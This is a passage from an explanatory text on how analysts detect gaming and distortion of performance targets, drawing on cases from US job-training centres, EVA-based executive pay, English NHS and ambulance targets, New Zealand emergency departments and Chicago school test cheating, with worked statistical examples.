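A fall in the correlation could mean that people are working productively but on the wrong mix of tasks, or that they are gaming the proxy at the expense of the true outcome. The test distinguishes these using the covariance, which is the average, over all cases, of the proxy's deviation from its mean multiplied by the true outcome's deviation from its mean. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation. In this test, a fall in the covariance indicates gaming if overall incentives have not weakened.

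In the invented example below, four training offices report a job-placement rate, and the true outcome is the average gain in trainees' monthly earnings. Once offices receive a bonus for placements, only office B changes its behaviour. In one version it only inflates its reported rate, while in the other, doing so also takes staff time away from training.

| Office | Before the bonus | B pads its figures | B pads and trains less |
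|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, $400 | 40%, $400 | 40%, $400 |
| B | 50%, $600 | 80%, $600 | 80%, $400 |
| C | 60%, $600 | 60%, $600 | 60%, $600 |
| D | 70%, $800 | 70%, $800 | 70%, $800 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Covariance (points × $100) | 15 | 15 | 6.25 |

Padding alone lowers the correlation but leaves the covariance at 15. When B also trains people less well, both fall.

The condition about overall incentives matters because weaker incentives can shrink the covariance without weakening the measure's link to the goal. If every office's distance from the average halved on both measures, the covariance would drop from 15 to 3.75, but the correlation would stay at 0.95.

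The test can detect distortion that differs between offices, but not changes that all offices share. If all four had padded their placement rates by 20 points and let earnings gains fall by $200, the correlation and covariance would be the same as before the bonus. The test also cannot locate a turning point, because it does not measure the average true outcome.

### Job training under performance standards

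Courty and Marschke applied their test to the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme, a federal programme that served disadvantaged people through more than 600 local training centres. Centres that met their performance standards typically received extra money, under rules that varied by state. The standards covered trainees' employment and wages and, in the early years, the cost of each job placement. The programme was meant to increase what people could earn, but the standards used the level of trainees' earnings rather than the increase, so a centre could score well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway.

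The early measures recorded whether trainees had a job, and at what wage, on the day they formally left the programme. Officials came to believe centres were favouring quick placements over substantial training, so in the early 1990s they switched to measuring outcomes about three months after trainees left. The switch created a natural experiment in which Courty and Marschke could compare how closely the follow-up measures tracked the programme's goal before and after those measures were rewarded.

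Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with distortion, which Sloof and van Praag describe as "weak support". Officials also phased out the cost measure as part of the same reforms, so centres were responding to more than one change. In an earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), Courty and Marschke interpreted a fall in the correlation as gaming. The published version's claim of distortion is safer, since the correlation alone cannot identify the kind of response.

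### Three kinds of harmful response

Other research on the same programme shows what the centres were doing. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, include a chapter in which Courty and Marschke distinguish three harmful responses:

| Response | Effect on the proxy | Effect on the true outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting manipulation | Raises it at no cost | None | Discount the reported figures |
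| Gaming | Raises it | Harms it, or wastes resources | Eliminate it |
| Misallocated effort | Out of proportion to the real benefit | Positive, but smaller than the same effort could achieve elsewhere | Add finer measures |

In a simple model, rewarding a proxy leads people to misallocate effort. Suppose each unit of effort on a task adds $m$ to the proxy and $v$ to the true outcome, and that $e$ units of effort cost $\tfrac{1}{2}ce^2$. Someone rewarded for the proxy puts in $m/c$ units, whereas $v/c$ units would maximize the true outcome minus the cost. Take two tasks with $c=1$. Quick job-search help has $m=4$ and $v=1$, and a long course has $m=1$ and $v=4$. A centre rewarded for the proxy puts 4 units into job-search help and 1 into the course, for a true value of 8. Reversing the two amounts would cost the same and produce 17.

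The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from when centres reported trainees' outcomes. Centres could wait up to 90 days after training ended, so they had an incentive to report employed trainees at once and hold back the others in case they found work. Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, with no improvement in training.

At the end of the year, the best time to report unemployed trainees also depended on how close a centre was to the standard. Suppose the standard is 60% and a centre has reported 100 trainees, 66 of them employed. It can report 10 unemployed trainees and still meet the standard, because 66 out of 110 is 60%, but it has to hold any others over to the next year to stay there. A centre far above the standard can report them all, and so can one that has already missed it, because it has no award left to lose.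 As this reasoning predicts, centres that were doing very well or poorly reported their unemployed trainees sooner at the end of the year.

Courty and Marschke classify the delays as gaming, rather than harmless accounting, because the delays seem to have diverted staff from training as well as moving outcomes between dates. Earnings gains were lower at centres that used timing more, although such centres may have been worse run in other ways. Gains were also lower for people trained in June, the last month of the programme year, when centres were more likely to cut training short. Differences between centres are less likely to explain the June pattern than the first one.

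The follow-up measures may have led centres to misallocate effort. There is some evidence that centres used quick fixes, such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the measurement date. This help had some value, but it took resources from activities that could have raised long-term earnings.

Officials thought the cost measure discouraged worthwhile longer courses. After it was removed, centres offered more classroom vocational training, which was expensive and produced the smallest earnings gains of the main types of training, and average gains fell. In this respect, the cost measure had been better aligned with the goal than officials believed.

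### Rewarded measures and the real effects of training

"Cream skimming", in which centres select applicants who are likely to score well, is harder to classify. The practice does harm only if those applicants benefit less from training than the people they displace. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, examined this with data from a randomised trial at 16 JTPA centres. After centres accepted applicants, the trial randomly gave some of them access to the programme and excluded the others for 18 months.

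A trial can estimate the average effect of training on a group but not its effect on an individual, because no one can both receive and not receive the same training. The researchers therefore formed 43 overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, education and recent employment. For men and women separately, they compared each group's estimated gain from training with its average result on four rewarded measures. They estimated gains in both earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, which gave 32 comparisons.

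The rewarded measures never explained more than 13% of the variation in gains. For women, 15 of the 16 relationships were negative. For example, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving was associated with an 18-month earnings gain $578 smaller. For men, 11 of the 16 were positive. Only one of the 32 relationships was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the measures were uninformative about gains than that they were negatively related to them. Even the first conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because noise in the estimated gains would hide part of any real relationship.

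Measures taken three months after people left the programme usually predicted the gains less well than measures taken on the day they left. Heckman and colleagues also found little evidence that cream skimming, or selecting people expected to score well on the measures, made the programme much more or less efficient. If the measures are almost unrelated to the gains, selecting people on them is close to selecting at random.

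Four of six other studies of training programmes reached similar conclusions about short-run measures, and two had mixed results. The study most favourable to these measures covered a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. The trainees were relatively similar and all received much the same training, so employment after the course may have been a better guide to its effect than in a programme with more varied trainees and services.

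Because centres were already earning rewards for these measures during the trial, the data cannot show whether rewards broke a link or whether there had never been one. Heckman and colleagues give an example of how such data can hide a loss:

| Group and service | True gain | Score on the rewarded measure |
|---|---|---|
| A, classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| A, job-search help | 40 | 40 |
| B, classroom training | 30 | 10 |
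| B, job-search help | 40 | 40 |

A centre that pursues the true gain will give classroom training to A and job-search help to B. Once the score earns rewards, both groups get job-search help, and A's gain falls from 100 to 40. The two groups now have the same gain and the same score, so nothing looks wrong in data from after the change. Adding data from before the change would not make the change-in-association test work either. The test is designed to detect a positive link that weakens, but here the link between score and gain was negative before the change and disappeared after it.

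### Regression to the mean in executive pay

Federal officials imposed the new measures on training centres, but companies choose their own, which can create a false sign of distortion. A correlation calculated from a few years of data is noisy. If the true correlation is 0.1, about one eight-year period in six will show a correlation of 0.5 or more by chance, assuming normally distributed data. A board that adopts a measure after such a period will probably see the correlation fall through regression to the mean, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

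Sloof and van Praag faced this problem when they studied companies that had tied executives' pay to Economic Value Added (EVA). EVA is after-tax operating profit minus a charge for the capital used to earn it. With a profit of $15 million, capital of $100 million and a 10% charge, EVA is $5 million. The proxy was the yearly change in EVA, and the true outcome was shareholders' return relative to the US stock market's.

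They identified 67 companies that had adopted the measure, mostly in the mid-1990s. Before adoption, the measure's correlation with shareholder returns was much higher in these companies than in similar companies that never adopted it, so regression to the mean alone could well have lowered the correlation afterward.

The researchers used two sets of control companies. One set matched the adopters' industry and size, to account for changes in the economy. The other matched the adopters' earlier correlation, so that both groups should regress to the mean by about the same amount. The table shows average correlations before and after adoption, for 34 pairs in the first comparison and 31 in the second.

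| Controls matched on | Years on each side | Adopters | Controls | Extra fall among adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size | 8 | 0.295 to 0.070 | 0.012 to 0.104 | 0.317 |
| Industry and size | 10 | 0.272 to 0.080 | 0.057 to 0.106 | 0.241 |
| Earlier correlation | 8 | 0.232 to 0.006 | 0.236 to 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Earlier correlation | 10 | 0.260 to 0.049 | 0.263 to 0.144 | 0.093 |

Matching controls to adopters on the earlier correlation roughly halved the apparent effect over eight years and reduced it by more than half over ten. In the ten-year comparison, the correlation fell more than half as much at control companies that had never adopted EVA as it did at adopters. The remaining difference was significant over eight years (p = 0.029) but not over ten (p = 0.135), and both tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. The evidence for distortion is therefore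 moderate, and an analyst without the second set of controls would have greatly overstated it.

Sloof and van Praag also infer gaming, because the covariance fell relative to the controls in all four comparisons. The evidence for this is weak, because between 77% and 86% of the difference came from a rise among the control companies rather than a fall among the adopters. In the eight-year comparison matched on correlation, the controls' average covariance rose from 2.7 to 5.8 although their average correlation fell, so their profits or share returns had probably become more variable. It is unclear whether the adopters' profits or returns would have done the same without EVA.

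Executives could have raised EVA by shifting profits between years or by rejecting investments that pay off slowly. Earlier research cited by Sloof and van Praag found that companies using such measures sold more assets and made fewer new investments. But a charge for capital is meant to discourage wasteful investment, so these changes may have been partly beneficial. Sloof and van Praag stress that EVA may still be better than the alternatives, because the test does not measure how much harm a distortion does.

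### How early the test can warn

The test needs data on the true outcome from before and after the reward begins, so it can confirm that a proxy has become distorted but cannot predict this when an organisation is choosing the proxy. The delay can be long. Sloof and van Praag used up to ten years of data on each side of adoption, and about 58% of the adopters they followed had dropped EVA within 11 years.

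Comparing many sites over a short period is faster than following each one for years, but it requires a large sample. An analyst would need about 190 independent sites in each period for a fall in correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 to reach two standard errors. The range of scores also has to stay similar between periods. If most sites move close to a target, the correlation can fall because their scores differ less, as it does among top scorers in the normal-error model.

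AI developers can get an answer sooner because they can compare the proxy with human ratings at every checkpoint. Akter and colleagues did this, tracking the correlation between an AI judge's scores and people's as it fell. The best opportunity for a public programme is a pilot that introduces the reward at randomly chosen sites and measures the true outcome at every site, rewarded or not. Choosing sites at random prevents the selection problem in the EVA study. It also lets officials compare average true outcomes with and without the reward, which would reveal harm that affects all rewarded sites equally.

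## Spikes at thresholds and other traces of gaming in reported figures

Gaming a pass mark can leave traces in the reported figures, so an analyst can look for it without measuring the true outcome. From 1996, ambulance services in England had a target of arriving within 8 minutes for 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. From 2002, the target counted heavily towards the government's published "star ratings", and the chief executives of failing services risked losing their jobs.

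Ambulance response times depend on distance and traffic, so the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as times get longer. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes records with a spike at the 8-minute target and few calls just after it. Inspectors had found that staff at one service were changing times of over 8 minutes to under 8. The inspectors then examined every English service and found signs of the same practice in about a third.

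*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains how the inspectors tested the sharpest breaks. They fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it over the next minute and compared the prediction with the records. For example, if the number of calls per ten seconds falls steadily from 1,000 to 900 in the minute before the eight-minute mark, the line predicts 4,980 calls in the minute after it. If the records show only 3,500, staff have probably moved well over 1,000 calls across the mark. The exact shortfall of 1,480 may overstate the number moved, because any moved calls also raise the end of the fitted line.

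One service had spikes at every whole minute because staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. An analyst who looked only at the spike at 8 minutes would have mistaken this rounding for gaming.

The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had improved a service's reported performance by at most 6%, whereas performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so editing explains only part of the gain. But other ways of making reported performance look better leave no spike. Starting the clock late, for example, shortens every recorded response time equally. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

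The practice continued after the spikes were found. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire service changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

### Comparing the two sides of a mark

A density test applies the same idea to any pass mark. It estimates how common results are just below the mark ($\hat f_-$) and just above it ($\hat f_+$), using a smooth curve on each side, and computes

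$$T=\frac{\hat f_+-\hat f_-}{\text{standard error of the difference}}.$$

If nobody aims at the mark, the two curves should meet there and $T$ should be close to zero. As a rough example, suppose 40 results fall in the percentage point below the mark and 110 in the point above it. The difference is 70, its standard error is about $\sqrt{150}$, or 12, and $T$ is about 5.7. A value that large would almost never occur by chance if the results were independent.

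A large $T$ shows that the mark influenced the results, but not how. Managers may have edited records, worked harder until they reached the mark, or let a good result slip back towards it. They may also avoid beating a target by much if they expect the next one to depend on this year's result. In English emergency departments, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits. The extra staff gave patients faster care, at least for a while, but the cancellations left other patients without their planned operations. A spike could therefore reflect useful effort or any of the three kinds of harmful response found in job training.

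A spike is easier to attribute to a target if the target changes. The government's target for vaccinating hospital staff against flu changed from year to year, and the spike moved with it, which rules out explanations such as a natural preference for round numbers.

### The 18-week standard

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a standard that at least 92% of patients on a hospital waiting list should have waited less than 18 weeks. Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, ran a density test at the 92% mark for each financial year. Their data covered 128 to 139 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, with one observation per trust per month.

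| Financial year | Median share waiting under 18 weeks | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 (3 months) | 92% | 6.32 | <0.001 |
| 2016/17 | 92% | 9.22 | <0.001 |
| 2017/18 | 91% | 9.53 | <0.001 |
| 2018/19 | 89% | 8.66 | <0.001 |
| 2019/20 | 85% | 6.77 | <0.001 |
| 2020/21 | 64% | 1.86 | 0.063 |
| 2021/22 (6 months) | 70% | 1.70 | 0.090 |

The p-values are probably too small, because the same trust appears up to 12 times a year and its monthly results are similar. This hardly weakens the evidence for the spikes before the pandemic, because they are so large.

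Trusts that missed the standard could at first lose up to 2.5% of their healthcare income in fines. The NHS formally dropped the fines in 2017/18, but the spike shrank only slightly. Quinn and colleagues suspect that trusts still wanted to avoid looking worse than their peers, in which case a target can put pressure on trusts even without a financial penalty.

The spike disappeared in 2020/21, when the pandemic left almost every trust unable to reach the 92% mark. Half of the monthly results lay between 56% and 71%. So few were near 92% that the test used results up to 7 percentage points away, compared with about 1.5 points in earlier years. The missing spike is weak evidence about how honestly trusts kept their records, since hardly any could have gained from a small adjustment.

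A trust below the target seems to have a reason to treat patients who have already waited more than 18 weeks, although Quinn and colleagues argue that the standard gives trusts none. Suppose that 1,000 patients will be on the list at the end of the month and 90 of them will be overdue, which gives a result of 91%. Treating one of those 90 raises the result slightly, whether that patient is already overdue or about to become so, while treating someone who has waited only a few weeks lowers it slightly. The standard therefore discourages trusts from treating patients who have not waited long, however urgent their condition, and a trust that has reached the target gains nothing more from treating overdue patients.

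### Three cancer standards

*Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* (Quinn, 2024) applies the same test to 13 years of cancer data.

| Standard | Mark | Fine per patient | Median result, first and last year | Years with a significant spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist within 2 weeks of referral | 93% | £200 | 96%, 85% | 3 of 13 |
| Start treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat | 96% | £1,000 | 99%, 95% | 3 of 13 |
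| Start treatment within 62 days of referral | 85% | £1,000 | 88%, 64% | 13 of 13 |

Only the 62-day standard had a consistent spike, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.016. Financial penalties alone cannot explain the difference, because all three standards carried one and the 31-day fine was as large as the 62-day fine. Quinn suggests that the 62-day standard differed because it was harder to meet, applied to fewer patients, and covered a longer pathway with more points at which a hospital could speed things up. The typical trust was comfortably above the 31-day threshold in most years, so it had little to gain from aiming at it.

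For the other two standards, six of 26 tests were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Some results may have been aimed at those standards too, but the test did not detect this reliably.

Small patient numbers could account for part of the 62-day spike. A trust that treats 20 patients in a month can score 80%, 85% or 90% but nothing in between, so some results will land exactly on 85% even if nobody aims for it. Running the test at 80% and 90%, where no target applied, would show how much of the spike this explains.

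The spike in the 62-day results persisted in 2022/23, although the median had fallen to 64%. The upper quartile was 73%, 12 points below the target, compared with a gap of 21 points for the 18-week standard in 2020/21. A density test can therefore still work when most organisations miss the target, provided that enough of them are close to it.

### Six hours in New Zealand emergency departments

In 2009 New Zealand set a target for 95% of emergency department patients to be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals that together saw over a quarter of the country's emergency patients. They computed three signs of gaming from the recorded lengths of stay.

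The simplest check uses the last digit of the recorded time. Among patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have stays of exactly 360, the last minute that meets the target. A much higher share suggests that staff recorded some late departures as 360 minutes.

To measure the size of a spike, the researchers divided the stays of admitted patients into 15-minute intervals and calculated

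$$\text{spike height}=a-\frac{b+c}{2},$$

where $a$ is the percentage of patients in the last interval before the six-hour mark, and $b$ and $c$ are the percentages in the intervals on either side. With 9% in the target interval, 4% before it and 2% after it, the height is 6.

The third sign is the share of patients who stay 15 minutes or less. Some hospitals can send patients referred by a family doctor straight to a short-stay unit. This can be good care, but counting those patients as emergency visits adds easy successes to the total.

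| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spike height, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 |

In 2009 only Hospital 2, which had introduced its own six-hour target a year earlier, had a visible spike. Rounding is therefore an unlikely cause, since staff would also have rounded times before there was a target. In 68 interviews, staff at all four hospitals also described, without being asked, "clock-stopping", in which colleagues recorded patients as gone while they were still in the department.

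At Hospital 4, 24% of emergency patients in 2012 had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes. Those patients alone don't explain how the hospital met the target. If 2.2% of all patients stayed too long, they made up about 2.9% of the other 76%, so about 97% of that group still met the target according to the records.

Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming increased as hospitals approached the target and gained more places to move patients to. They also concluded that gaming intensified after the real improvements, most of which came in the first 18 months. If so, a growing spike would be a sign that a target has already produced most of its real improvements and needs changing. Hospital 4 fits this less well, because its reported performance stayed low until a new department opened in early 2011, and its signs of gaming rose steeply over the same period. Four hospitals are also too few to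 establish a general pattern.

In the commentary *Games People Play*, Lines (2021) notes that the share of times recorded as exactly 360 minutes ranged from 11%, close to the expected figure, to 38%. Lines argues that such checks should be routine for anyone who uses performance data, alongside independent audits, which New Zealand did not have for this target. Lines also asks whether a lower target would have brought the same benefits. The New Zealand data cannot show this, because every hospital had the same target.

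### Evidence that the targets worked

Reported improvements can be real even when the figures show signs of gaming. In 2000 the English government set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment, starting at 18 months and falling to 6 months by the end of 2005. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime. They estimated that the English policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11%, so hospitals had not shortened waits by treating fewer people.

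The estimated 13-day effect depends heavily on the comparison with Scotland. After allowing for a trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by 12 days in Scotland and fell by less than a day in England. If English waits would otherwise have followed the Scottish pattern, the effect is mostly an increase that England avoided. That assumption has some support from a research summary by LSE, where Bevan works, which reports that Scotland's performance came to match England's after Scotland strengthened accountability for its own targets.

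The number of English ambulance services that met the 8-minute target for the most urgent calls rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05, while services in Wales and Scotland still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. But English services made almost no progress in reaching less urgent calls within 8 minutes, which the star ratings did not reward.

Patient surveys can act as a held-out measure of waiting times. In 2004/05 English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember, so the 19-point gap may not all be gaming. The survey figure had also risen, from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter.

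Hospitals might also meet a target by neglecting care that nobody measures. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* calls this output distortion and distinguishes it from gaming. Propper and colleagues found no sign of it in emergency admissions, lengths of stay or death rates. Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points more in England than in Scotland.

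A later study of England's four-hour emergency target between 2002 and 2007 also found no harm, and possibly some benefit to quality. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* criticises that study for examining only deaths and admissions, and for pooling hospitals that may each have gamed the target differently. National averages can miss serious local harm. Bevan and Hood describe an eye department that met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The appointment figures did not show this harm, which came to light only because staff had filed incident reports.

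### Patients who leave the list without treatment

The English waiting data also show a clear case of manipulation without a spike. Hospitals under more pressure from the target took more people off their lists, but Propper and colleagues found no cluster of patients treated just before the maximum wait. The target tightened every year, so a hospital that let patients wait until just under one year's limit would have had trouble meeting the next year's.

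The researchers measured pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. Each extra percentage point was associated with about 2% more suspensions, which temporarily stop the clock, and nearly 3% more removals. A hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure made about 400 more admissions per quarter than one at the 10th, along with 180 more removals and 70 more suspensions.

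A hospital trust can sometimes meet a percentage target by removing a few overdue patients from its waiting list. A trust with 90 overdue patients on a list of 1,000 could raise the share within the time limit from 91% to 92% by deleting 11 of them. But lists also include people who have died, moved, recovered or been treated elsewhere, and removing them makes the figures more accurate. Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals they found probably either reflected better management or were too few to affect patients' health overall. They acknowledge that the death rates they used cover only patients who received treatment, and so would not show harm to anyone wrongly removed.

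Neither a count of removals nor a fall in the waiting list after a round of record checks can therefore show whether hospitals are correcting their lists or gaming them. An auditor would have to trace a random sample of removed patients and find out how many still needed care. It would also help to know whether removals concentrate among patients close to the limit or in the days before the waiting list is counted. Some concentration among long waiters is natural because they have had more time to recover or go elsewhere, but that would not explain a jump at the limit itself.

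Audits of NHS waiting lists have found both errors and signs of deliberate misreporting. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records. The causes ranged from junior staff following a mistaken procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation. In spot checks at 41 trusts the next year, the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

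### Answer sheets that give cheating away

Schools leave a more detailed record than hospitals because a test captures dozens of answers from every pupil. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used such records from Chicago's public schools for 1993 to 2000 to look for teachers or administrators who had changed pupils' answers or supplied the right ones. This cheating is cruder than the coaching behind much score inflation, and it leaves different traces.

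One trace is a gain that fades. Pupils who have learned more should keep most of the benefit, while pupils whose answers someone altered should fall back the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes and computed

$$\text{SCORE}=(\text{rank of this year's gain})^2+(1-\text{rank of next year's gain})^2.$$

A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 and then 0.60, for a score of 1.06.

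The other trace is an odd pattern of answers within a class. Jacob and Levitt looked for the least likely block of identical answers, such as several weak pupils giving the same correct answers to the last five questions. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether that similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. They ranked classes on all four measures and added the squared ranks.

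Among ordinary classes, suspicious answers were almost unrelated to large gains that later faded. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, such gains were far more common, and Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating. Suppose that 100 classes have suspicious answers and that 10 of them would have a fading gain by chance. If 25 do, about 15 have probably cheated. The calculation does not identify which ones, so accusing all 25 would be wrong in about 10 cases.

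*To Catch a Cheat*, the same researchers' article in Education Next, estimates that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year on at least one of four subject tests. After Chicago introduced penalties for low-scoring schools in 1996, cheating became about 29% more likely in classes well below average but did not change significantly in classes well above it. The true rate is probably higher, because the method missed many moderate cases when the researchers tested it by altering answer sheets themselves, and it is unlikely to detect a teacher who allows extra time.

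Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt check their method on current test results. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how they chose about 120 classrooms for a second test in spring 2002, run by specially trained staff three to four weeks after the first. They could not wait a year to see which gains faded, so they selected suspect classrooms using only the answer patterns and the gains so far. For comparison, they included classrooms with large gains but normal answer patterns, and others chosen at random.

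The classes most likely to have cheated had gained nearly twice as much as a typical class on the first test. On the second, their gains dropped to about the city average. Regression to the mean cannot explain a drop that large, because the classes with large gains and normal answers did even better in reading the second time and only slightly worse in maths. These group averages do not show how many of the suspected classes were innocent. The district investigated 29 classrooms before deciding on any punishment.
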